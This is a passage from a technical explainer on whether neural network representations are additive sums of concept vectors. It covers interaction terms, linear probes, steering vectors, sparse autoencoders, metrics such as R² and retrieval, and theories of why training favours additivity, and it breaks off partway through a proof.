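# When concept representations in neural networks do not add up: occlusion, binding, negation, relations and context

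## What does it mean for a representation to be the sum of its parts?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and these numbers are called activations. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In a language model, each word has its own list at each layer. A list of d numbers can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space, so researchers can compare, add and subtract representations. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and how they compute with it. Much of this research is based on the idea that the representation of a complicated input is the sum of simpler vectors, one for each concept in the input.

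The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Gender therefore seemed to be a direction in the space, the same for monarchs as for everyone else. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on analogy questions of this form but below 30% on a larger benchmark of them.

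The general version is the linear representation hypothesis, which Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write in its plainest form:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the representation and each c is the vector for one concept that is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), whose version made the name popular, also gives each concept a strength, so h becomes a weighted sum. Only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words in a very complicated way, but the hypothesis is only that sarcasm, once the network has computed it, is added to the vector as one more term.

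Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they sort assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools and never test it. They also distinguish a strong version, that every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples, and the weak version is close to unfalsifiable because finding a nonlinear feature does not contradict it.

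One of those counterexamples is weaker evidence against addition than it seems. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so "day of the week" is not a single direction. But each day can still have a fixed vector on that circle, which adds to whatever else the sentence contains. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important property is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, whether or not each one is one-dimensional. Most interpretability work could adapt to circles with little change, but if features did not add, he writes, it would be "back to the drawing board".

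### The sum on a grid

To test whether a representation is the sum of its parts, we first have to choose the parts. Suppose the inputs are pictures that vary in colour and shape. The representations compose additively if we can assign one vector to each colour and one to each shape so that every picture's representation is its colour vector plus its shape vector plus the same constant vector. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that this holds exactly when the difference between two representations depends only on what changed between the inputs. For example, changing red to blue must add the same vector for squares as for circles.

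The part vectors are not unique, because adding a fixed vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the vectors for each factor to average to zero, so a "red" vector always represents red relative to the other colours in the set.

The smallest case has two parts, each present or absent. Write r(1,1) for the representation of an input with both, r(1,0) and r(0,1) for the inputs with one, and r(0,0) for the input with neither. The interaction term is

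I = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

and the representations compose additively exactly when I is zero. Suppose a network has only two activations, and gives these representations:

| | not square | square |
|---|---|---|
| not red | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| red | (2,0) | (1,3) |

Red alone moves the vector by (2,0) and square alone moves it by (0,1), so the sum predicts (2,1) for the red square. The observed vector is (1,3), so I, the observed vector minus the predicted one, is (−1,2). Equivalently, turning red moves a square by (1,2) and a non-square by (2,0), and the difference is (−1,2). Because I includes the last term, r(0,0), shifting all four vectors by the same amount, such as (5,5), does not change it.

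A different choice of part vectors would spread the misfit across the grid instead of leaving it all on the red square, but would not remove it. Trager and colleagues show that simple averages give the best additive approximation. On this grid, the best sum misses every corner by a quarter of I, with alternating sign, and no other choice of part vectors does better on average. Whether I is zero does not depend on the coordinates used for the activations, but its length does. This makes it harder to determine how large the departure from additivity is than whether there is one. Researchers usually measure its size by the share of variance that the best sum explains.

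If representations are additive, the vectors at three corners of the grid determine the fourth. This prediction becomes much more demanding on larger grids. Ten colours and ten shapes give a hundred pictures, whose vectors could span a hundred dimensions. By Trager and colleagues' bound, additive vectors span at most nineteen. Vectors picked at random would fail this test, so when a trained network comes close to passing it, we learn something about the network.

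### Adding, reading and steering

"Red is linearly represented" can mean that a fixed vector for red adds to the vectors for everything else, that a linear classifier can detect red in the representation, or that adding some vector to the activations makes the network behave as if it had seen red. People often switch between these meanings. Lee and colleagues report an influential attempt by Park and co-workers to unify three similar notions by choosing a suitable way to measure angles between vectors. The mathematics covers only a language model's final layer, while most of the experiments are on middle layers. Outside the final layer, each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

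A linear probe detects whether a concept is present. A researcher collects representations h of inputs with and without the concept, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe is accurate on held-out examples, the concept is linearly readable. Concepts can be linearly readable even when the representation is not a sum. In the grid above, a probe for red can test whether the first number exceeds one half, and a probe for square can apply the same test to the second number. Both probes are right on all four inputs, even though the interaction term is (−1,2).

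Something similar happens in a production model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average representations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model represents the count as a single direction.

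The reverse implication also fails, since a representation can be an exact sum without a linear classifier being able to detect each concept. Suppose two concepts share a single activation, and the first adds 1 to it while the second adds 2. The four combinations then give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and anyone who knows the code can recover both concepts from the sum. But the first concept is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold on the activation can detect it.

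That toy code is an extreme case of superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many concepts into a few activations and then recover them. When most concepts were present most of the time, the networks kept only the few most important. When each concept was rare, they stored more, for instance five in two dimensions, because concepts with overlapping vectors seldom occurred together and a nonlinear step could filter out the small errors that remained. Overlapping vectors can still add up exactly, so overlap is different from interaction, although the two are easily confused.

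Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many more dimensions an additive representation needs if its concepts must also be linearly readable. Suppose there are m possible concepts, of which at most k occur at once, and the representation is an exact sum. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. If the decoding must be done by linear probes, the number needed grows roughly with the square of k. This is because a probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present whose vector is not at right angles to the probe, and these errors can add up. The best probe for a concept therefore need not point along the concept's own vector, since it also has to stay close to right angles with the vectors of the others.

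A probe depends on the sum mostly when someone uses it on combinations that were not in its training data. Under additive composition, red contributes the same amount to the probe's score whatever shape it is combined with. With an interaction, the score for red squares contains an extra term, w·I. If a researcher fits a red probe on only the other three corners of the grid and makes the margin between red and not red as wide as possible, the dividing line falls where the first number equals 1, and the red square, at (1,3), lies exactly on it.

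Number and kind of image can interact, meaning that the change in the vector from two to three depends on the kind of image. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether 46 image models encode this change in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They always found a consistent direction within each kind of image, but a direction taken from one kind matched the direction for another better than chance in only 46.9% of cases.

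Steering vectors depend on additivity much more than probes do. A steering vector is one that a researcher adds to a network's activations while it runs to change its behaviour, for example to make a chatbot refuse more or flatter less. A common way to compute one is to take the average representation of inputs that have a property and subtract the average of those that lack it. The justification is essentially additivity itself. If a concept always contributes the same vector, then adding that vector should have the same effect as adding the concept. On the grid, a steering vector for red estimated from non-squares is (2,0). Adding it to the square gives (2,1), but the network represents a red square as (1,3). Later layers might treat the two alike, but the sum doesn't guarantee this, and it isn't obvious that the network will behave normally when given a vector it never produces for any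 of these inputs.

Even if a representation were a perfect sum of its parts, a vector that predicts a behaviour might not steer it, because a network can carry information that its later layers ignore. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a subtler way this could happen, using a hypothetical layer that adds to each word's representation a transformed copy of the previous word's. Toxicity then has two vectors at every position, v for "this word is toxic" and Av for "the previous word was toxic", where A is the transformation. A probe trained at the end of prompts, where the last word is usually harmless, might learn only Av and predict toxic continuations quite well. Subtracting Av from the activations could still have little effect if the next word depends mainly on v. The paper cites several experimental studies which did find that the best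 vector for predicting a behaviour was different from the best one for steering it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason not to treat a probe's weights as a steering vector. If we multiply the first activation by ten and have the next layer divide it by ten, the network computes the same thing as before. But a steering vector (1,1) must now become (10,1) to have the same effect, and a probe with weights (1,1) must become (0.1,1) to give the same score. The two were identical before the rescaling and now point in quite different directions, so "the direction for red" has no meaning until we specify which one we mean.

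### Buying additivity with more concepts

We can easily make any interaction disappear by treating the combination as another concept. If "red square" is a concept that is present whenever red and square are both present, and its vector is (−1,2), then (2,0) + (0,1) + (−1,2) = (1,3), and the sum is exact.

Engels and colleagues note that one can always write a representation as a sum of functions of the input in some trivial way. Finding such a sum therefore shows nothing about the network. Elhage and colleagues conceded at the outset that linearity "depends on what you consider to be the features". Calling a representation the sum of its parts is informative only if the parts were fixed in advance.

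Some changes of parts are legitimate, though. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues retell, Neel Nanda and co-workers probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The second set of probes used the same network and activations but a better description of the board. Unlike the "red square" manoeuvre, this change adds no concepts, and the new description still yields predictions about boards nobody has looked at.

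The number of vectors grows quickly if each combination of concepts needs its own. Twenty colours and fifty shapes need 70 vectors if they add and 1,000 if every pair has a separate vector. With thirty materials as well, the figures are 100 and 30,000. Zhang and McCoy use sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Treating the bare words as parts takes 82 vectors, but then "the chef will see the actor" has the same sum. Giving every sentence its own vector takes 29,645. Treating "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as different parts takes 159 and keeps the two sentences distinct (tensor product representations are a systematic way of doing this). That number is manageable for one sentence pattern, but Zhang and McCoy judge the number of separate concepts "hopelessly large" for language in general, with all its grammatical positions and all the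 words that can fill them.

The other disadvantage of a combined concept is that learning it doesn't help a network learn related ones. The network has to learn the vector for "red square" from red squares, and the vector for "red triangle" separately from red triangles. Similarly, researchers can't calculate the vector for "red triangle" from those for "red square", "blue square" and "blue triangle", as they could if the vectors were additive.

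Networks may still represent some combinations separately. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a code with a separate neuron for every pairing of colour and shape. The code is wasteful, but it can represent a red circle next to a blue square without confusing which colour goes with which shape. He notes that a linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on this code by adding up the neurons for red shapes, although nothing in the code corresponds to red by itself. Some combinations plainly need their own vector. "Green house", one of the phrases Trager and colleagues discuss, has a meaning that "green" and "house" do not supply. The claim that representations are sums can still be refuted if its exceptions are few and fixed in advance, but not if any combination may count as an exception.

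The choice of parts matters especially with sparse autoencoders, which find the parts automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, sometimes millions, and rebuilds each representation as a weighted sum of a few. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of dictionary vectors used. Because the method always builds a sum, a good reconstruction is not evidence that the representation is a sum of the parts an analyst has in mind. The dictionary might contain "red" and "square", or "red square", or all three. The penalty gives some reason to expect combinations, because one vector for "red square" can replace separate vectors for the colour and the shape.

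If a network stores ordered pairs by transforming one member, as in the toxicity example, the dictionary may also contain two vectors for every concept, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A LessWrong post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tried to demonstrate that sparse autoencoders tend to learn combinations of features, using artificial data for which the true features should be known. After a commenter worked through the mathematics, the post's author agreed that the supposed combinations in the first dataset were the true features.

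## How is a departure from the sum measured?

Once a researcher has chosen the parts, every test of additivity uses a set of inputs, a list of the parts in each input, and the network's representations of those inputs at one layer. The tests differ in what they compute from these data, and some miss departures from the sum that others detect.

### From fitted sums to swapped parts

The most common test is a regression, which fits one vector per part and returns the share of variance that the best sums explain:

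R² = 1 − (total squared distance from the representations to their fitted sums) ÷ (total squared distance from the representations to their average)

R² is 1 if the representations are exact sums and 0 if the sums predict the representations no better than their average does. The grid in the previous section, where the sum predicted (2,1) for a red square and the network gave (1,3), has an R² of 0.86.

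That is less impressive than it sounds, because four random vectors would score 0.67 on average. Subtracting the mean leaves three independent differences, and a fitted sum can always fit two of them. On a ten-by-ten grid, the sum can fit 18 of 99, so random vectors would score about 0.18.

Researchers can solve this problem by predicting combinations that they left out of the fit. For example, they fit the part vectors without any red squares, add the vectors for red and square, and measure the distance from the sum to the true representation of a red square. On the small grid, this distance is 2.24. The vector for a plain square, (0,1), is equally far from the red square, so adding the vector for red does not bring the prediction any closer.

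Vector analogies, such as king − man + woman, make the same prediction on one two-by-two grid at a time. The analogy returns the candidate most similar to the predicted vector. As Lee and colleagues describe, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The result depends heavily on the list of candidates. On the small grid, the prediction (2,1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the red square but 0.89 with the red non-square, so the analogy returns the red non-square, which is one of the terms in the question. If the test excludes those terms, as many tests do, the red square is the only candidate left and the analogy succeeds by default.

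Nearest-neighbour retrieval tests predictions across a whole dataset. For each predicted vector, the researcher searches all the observed representations and reports how often the correct one is the closest, or among the closest five. Retrieval can catch a small error that moves the prediction closer to the wrong input's representation. It does not measure the size of the error, and finding the correct match is easier when the inputs are few or very different from one another.

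*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) defines an older, more general form of these fits, called tree reconstruction error. Besides the representations, it requires a tree for each input showing how its parts combine, a rule for combining two vectors, and a measure of distance. The procedure searches for the part vectors that bring the composed vectors closest to the actual representations, and the error is the average distance that remains. With addition as the rule and squared distance as the measure, this is the regression above.

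Andreas also found several ways to misread the result. If the rule can be anything at all, some rule always gives zero error, because it can simply look up the answer for each combination. Addition, on the other hand, cannot distinguish a green square and a blue triangle from a green triangle and a blue square, so for scenes like these the paper used a rule that transforms the two members of a pair differently before adding them. A low error can also come from a useless representation. In a game where one network described objects to another, many of the codes with low error were trivial, such as one message for every object. A constant is a perfect sum. (R² doesn't reward this, since it divides by the total variance.)

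Andreas tested the method on vectors for words and two-word phrases, trained on news text. Phrases tended to have smaller errors when people rated their meanings as following more closely from their words, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" were among the phrases closest to the sums of their word vectors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the furthest. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) later applied the method to phrases in language models, using each model's own representations of the two halves of a phrase and fitting only the rule that combines them.

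The last test edits the representation of a scene by subtracting the vector for one part and adding the vector for another. If the representations are sums, the result should match the representation of the scene with that part replaced. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tried this on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The images were computer-generated scenes of two coloured solids, and the parts were whole objects, such as "red cube".

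When the two objects had neither colour nor shape in common, the edited vector was closest to the intended scene every time. When they shared one or the other, this fell to 38%. The paper's main table covers only the scenes with nothing shared, and the rest are in an appendix. The 38% may itself be too high, because each object's vector was an average over scenes that included the target. With vectors taken from pictures of a single object, the figures were 97% when the objects shared neither attribute and 8% when they shared one. A swap test therefore needs to include scenes where the objects share a colour or shape.

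### A two-step diagnostic

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined several of these tests in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* and applied them to sentences, words and the users of a film-rating site. Each item has a vector from a trained model and a list of attributes coded as zeros and ones.

The first step, canonical correlation analysis, finds a weighted combination of the attributes and a weighted combination of the activations that correlate as strongly as possible across items, then finds further such pairs. Each pair has a correlation, and a high one is evidence that the attributes can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the representation is additive. The second step is the held-out prediction described above. The researchers remove one item, fit a vector to each attribute using the rest, and predict the missing item from its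 attributes. They score the prediction by squared distance, cosine similarity and retrieval. They repeat both steps with the attribute lists shuffled among the items, usually 100 times.

The sentences were 2,458 requests to a dialogue system, each with three or four labels from a set of 47. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". In the first step, the correlations for two sentence models, SBERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, were significantly higher than with shuffled labels. The researchers skipped this step for Llama 2 7B because its vectors were too long. For the second step, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same labels, which left 90 label combinations to predict. They also tested saved copies of the language model BERT from different points in its training.

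| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Right answer in top five | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% | 4% |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 55% | 4% |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% | 4% |

The untrained BERT has the highest cosine in the table, but this is not evidence of additivity, because shuffled labels give an equally high cosine. It gives all sentences nearly the same vector, so any prediction points in roughly the right direction. Guo and colleagues conclude that these vectors do not capture the concepts and that additivity emerges in training.

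Retrieval doesn't fit that account so well. The untrained network puts the right combination in the top five 44% of the time, about ten times the shuffled rate, and after a million training steps the figure is again 44%. This is probably because requests of the same kind share words, and a network with random weights still gives different words different vectors. Much of what the test detects in a trained model could therefore be shared vocabulary. The results for SBERT's layers also suggest this. At layer 0, the network has not yet combined any words, so the sentence vector is just an average of its word vectors, and retrieval succeeds 59% of the time. The success rate rises to 66% at layer 4 and is back at 59% in the final layer.

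The researchers used MovieLens, a dataset of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They learned a vector of 50 numbers for each user from the ratings alone, then measured how well these vectors matched the users' gender, age and occupation. The leading correlations were about three times as high as with shuffled attributes, and they rose by about half between the fifth and the 300th pass through the data. To test additivity, the researchers divided the users into 14 groups, one for each combination of gender and seven age bands, and predicted each group's average vector as the sum of an age vector and a gender vector. The predictions had a cosine of 0.97 with the true averages and a squared error of 0.04, and they identified the right group 94% of the time. The paper presents this as generalisation to new users, but the groups contain more than 400 people each on average, so individual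 tastes could differ greatly from the sum and still give this result.

The results were weakest for words, whose embeddings came from word2vec. These embeddings correlated above the shuffled level both with vectors trained on WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and with lists of suffixes. But in the additive test, on 278 words such as "weightily" (weight + y + ly), the cosine between predicted and actual vectors was only 0.44. The squared error was 39.85, about 9% below the best shuffled run. A word's root and suffixes predict part of its vector, but most of the vector remains unexplained.

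### How a high R² can hide the failure that matters

R² weights each part of a representation by its variance, which is a poor measure of importance. Suppose every picture shows two objects. Their colours are either red and blue or green and yellow, their shapes either a cube and a sphere or a cone and a cylinder, and the background is light or dark. This gives eight possible lists of parts, and each list fits two pictures. For example, a red cube with a blue sphere has the same parts as a blue cube with a red sphere.

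Now suppose a network represents each of the sixteen pictures by four numbers: 3 or −3 for the pair of colours, 3 or −3 for the pair of shapes, 1 or −1 for the background, and 1 or −1 for which colour goes with which shape. On a light background, the two pictures above might be:

- red cube, blue sphere: (3, 3, 1, 1)
- blue cube, red sphere: (3, 3, 1, −1)

The best sum of part vectors is (3, 3, 1, 0) for both pictures, because they have the same parts. The total variance is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, and the sum misses only the last 1. R² is therefore 0.95, and the interaction term carries 5% of the variance. The cosine between prediction and truth is 0.97. Yet only the interaction term contains information about which parts go together. A linear probe can read the pairing perfectly from the fourth number of the original vector, but no method can recover it from the sum. Retrieval reveals the problem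 only if the scoring is strict, because the right picture ties with its twin for first place. The top answer is right half the time, but the top five always include the right picture.

Something close to this happens in CLIP's text encoder. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh gave it captions such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" and found that a sum of vectors for the individual words explained 83–84% of the variance. They then subtracted that sum from each representation and trained new linear probes on the remainder. The accuracy of probes for single concepts fell from 100% to 6%, but probes for whole objects, which have to distinguish a red cube from a blue one, still reached 99%. The remainder therefore contained the information about which colour went with which shape. It also still contained information about colour, since a caption that mentions a red cube mentions red, but a linear probe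 for colour could no longer read it. When the researchers instead subtracted the vectors of randomly chosen concepts, the single-concept probes still reached 92%, so the drop to 6% was not simply damage from subtracting something large.

A feature's share of the variance can be as small as 5% in a trained network. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and did so perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, where both features had the same role, the simple one explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one around 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the underlying experiments, which measured each feature's share by regressing the representations on the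 feature's values. Much of the gap came from the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network learned the nonlinear feature first.

This affects any method that measures importance by variance. Lampinen and colleagues show that principal component analysis, which plots the directions of greatest variance, displayed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Methods that compare two networks by the distances between their representations were also misleading, because they made a network trained on both features look very similar to one that had learned only the simple feature.

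One partial remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that every direction has the same variance. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives an example with two concepts in which the representation does not encode the second. R² was still 0.991 because the first concept accounted for most of the variance, but it fell to 0.564 after whitening. On the sixteen pictures, whitening lowers R² from 0.95 to 0.75 because the pairing then accounts for a quarter of the variance.

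But the same paper restricts the measurement to the directions that linear probes for the individual parts use. This excludes whatever else the network represents, which is reasonable if the question is only about the parts. For the sixteen pictures, those directions are the first three numbers. The restriction therefore excludes the pairing, and R² becomes 1.00, with or without whitening. Three defensible procedures thus give 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00 for the same vectors, and the highest score comes from the procedure that leaves out the departure from the sum.

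A low R² can be misread too. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh built examples in which linear classifiers identify every part without error even though R² is as low as 0.32. R² can also fall because the list of parts is incomplete, or because inputs with the same parts vary in other ways. Guo and colleagues give the example of a cinema's name that reveals its location even when the sentence doesn't have the location label. Random variation would not recur across different inputs with the same combination of parts, so a researcher should check whether the remainder does before attributing it to an interaction.

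### What to compare a score with

Since random vectors can score 0.67 and untrained networks can retrieve the right answer 44% of the time, an additivity score means little without a comparison. Holding out combinations corrects for fitting too many vectors to too few inputs, but not for additivity that was already in the input. A caption is a list of words, and even random weights preserve some of that structure. The evidence that training produced additivity is therefore the gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores. In the CLIP experiments, the sum of concept vectors explained up to 56% of the variance in an untrained text encoder, against 84% in the trained one. For image models, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh report 0.12–0.42 for an untrained network and 0.4–0.6 for trained ones.

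Shuffling the labels is a weaker control. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) used an early version, dividing the tree reconstruction error by the error obtained with randomly assigned attributes. A lower error than with shuffled labels shows only that the parts have some consistent effect on the representation. The sixteen pictures would pass easily, as would almost any network that responds to its input. Lee and colleagues similarly criticize significance tests of this kind, including the two-step diagnostic, because they can reject a particular assumption about what unstructured vectors look like but cannot establish that the structure is linear.

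Finally, the length of the vectors matters. Many systems divide each representation by its length before using it, and this can create an interaction where there was none. For example, the four representations (1,1), (3,1), (1,3) and (3,3) form an exact sum. After division by length, the first and last both become (0.71, 0.71), so two different inputs have the same vector, and the interaction term is (0.15, 0.15) instead of zero. Cosine similarity also ignores differences in length. It rises when all the vectors share a large constant component, as in the untrained BERT, so it is safer to subtract the average first. Squared error does depend on length, and multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the error by a hundred. For BERT, squared error went from 29 before training to 65 after 20,000 steps and 21 after two million. Without the total variance at each point, we can't tell whether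 the sums became worse and then better or the vectors only spread out and then moved closer together.

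## Where does the sum hold, and why would training produce it?

The first evidence that trained networks represent combinations as sums came from word-vector analogies such as king − man + woman. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) presents models intended to preserve such regularities. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that simple addition also combines meanings, so "Russian" plus "river" should be close to "Volga River". It attributes this to training, which makes each word's vector predict the words around it on a logarithmic scale. Adding two vectors therefore multiplies their predicted probabilities, and the sum favours words that are likely to occur near both "Russian" and "river".

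The usual scoring overstated how well the analogies worked. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used a standard set of 14 kinds of analogy, such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?". When Linzen let the method return any word, 93% of its answers were the last word of the question, here "scream". Excluding the question's own words raised accuracy to about 60%, but some of that accuracy did not depend on the difference between "debug" and "debugging". For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the singular-to-plural difference instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Such shortcuts did poorly on superlatives, so successes there are better evidence of a consistent direction.

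In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeated the analogies in Llama 2 7B. With the raw representations, the right word was the nearest neighbour 47% of the time. They then multiplied each representation by weights from 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. (Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.) This raised accuracy to 80%, and accuracy did not fall when they kept only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. The sum therefore holds much better in one part of the representation than in the whole, which also contains spelling and grammar. The list of candidates was short, but it seems to have included the question's own words, since the wrong answers were often those words.

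Some relations cannot be represented by adding a fixed vector. If "opposite" were such a vector, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again would have to give "possible". This only works if the vector is zero, in which case "possible" and "impossible" would have the same representation.

### How a language model adds up a fact

Factual recall is the best example of addition inside a language model. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) prompted the model Pythia-2.8b with text such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each component of such a model adds its output to a running total, and a nearly linear map turns the final total into a score for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component contributed to the score for "Italy".

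Some attention heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of associated words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read mainly from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. The model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest total score because it is both associated with the Colosseum and a country, even though several of these components would not have ranked it first on their own.

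Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for numbers divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The score is positive only when both conditions hold. Adding and then choosing the highest score can compute a logical "and".

The total is a sum of component outputs in every model of this kind, so the new finding by Chughtai and colleagues is that many components depend on only one part of the prompt. One subject head, for example, still noticeably raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The heads that read from the relation raise the scores of about the same countries whatever the subject is. Patching the main relation heads, by overwriting their outputs with those from another run, did not reduce performance on average.

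The separation is incomplete, though. A group of mixed heads reads from both places, and what they read from the relation's words often already favours the correct answer because earlier layers have copied information about the subject there, so the two parts interact. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was small and hand-written, and included only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models use this method because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one deep one. Adding "not" to the prompt would be a harder test, since it should reverse the push towards "Italy" rather than add another.

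### Why predicting the next word could favour sums

The statistics of text may partly explain why training produces the sum. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) starts from the fact that analogies such as king − man + woman still work after all the word pairs involved, such as king–queen and man–woman, are removed from the training text, so the network can't be learning the relation from sentences that mention both members of a pair. The paper's model gives each word a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and uses them to derive how often two words occur together. If every attribute multiplies this frequency by its own factor, the logarithm of the frequency is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors fitted to the logarithm then add up in the same way. This fits the observation that analogies work better with logarithms than with the raw frequency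 ratios, and the model agrees well with word counts from Wikipedia.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, promotes linear structure in language models. Its proof covers a simplified problem in which only the vectors for output words change, while those for contexts stay fixed. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory applies only to the final layer. They also cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

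In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a more general explanation. They generated training data from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The network receives only the tokens, with no explicit information that five processes produced them.

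To predict the next token, the network must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. Each process has a three-dimensional state space, and because probabilities sum to one, two numbers are enough to describe a belief about it. A belief about all five processes together could need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. But if the processes are independent, the joint probability is the product of five separate ones, so 5 × 2 = 10 numbers are enough. The representation can then be the sum of five vectors, one for each process, in subspaces at right angles to one another.

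The trained networks did this. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations, and by the end only 11 were. A wider network with 480 activations had ample room for all 242 dimensions but gave similar results. The processes don't have to be fully independent, as long as beliefs about them stay independent once the tokens are known. The networks still separated the processes when each one influenced those after it in a chain.

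Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An unlikely token might then be random, which weakens its evidence about all five processes at once, so the beliefs about them become correlated and a sum of five separate vectors loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded under heavy noise but stayed close to ten dimensions with 20% noise.

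Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for separate parts. But the early sums might just be the quickest way to reduce most of the prediction error. The dimension count also ignores the last 5% of the variance, which can contain an interaction, as the sixteen pictures in the previous section showed.

### What recognising new combinations requires

Suppose we want a probe for red to work on combinations missing from its training data, whichever ones are missing. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis et al.) proves that, under certain assumptions, this is possible only if the representations are sums.

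The theorem applies to linear probes trained on the representations of a fixed network. Each of k concepts is either present or absent, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. Gradient descent trains the probes with the usual classification loss, which leads to the widest possible margin between the two classes. A valid training set contains either just over half of all combinations, or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. The two main requirements are that probes trained on any valid set classify every combination correctly, and that they give the same probabilities whichever valid set they were trained on. It follows that the representations are exact sums of concept vectors, and that the vectors for different concepts are at right angles.

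With only red and square as concepts, any three corners of the grid make a valid training set, and the proof is short:

1. Leave out the red square. The only red example is now the red non-square, and a widest-margin probe gives a lone example a score of exactly 1. By leaving out other corners, we can make each picture in turn the only example of its colour class. The probe has to be the same every time, so all red pictures score 1 and all others score −1, whatever their shape. The same is true of the probe for square.
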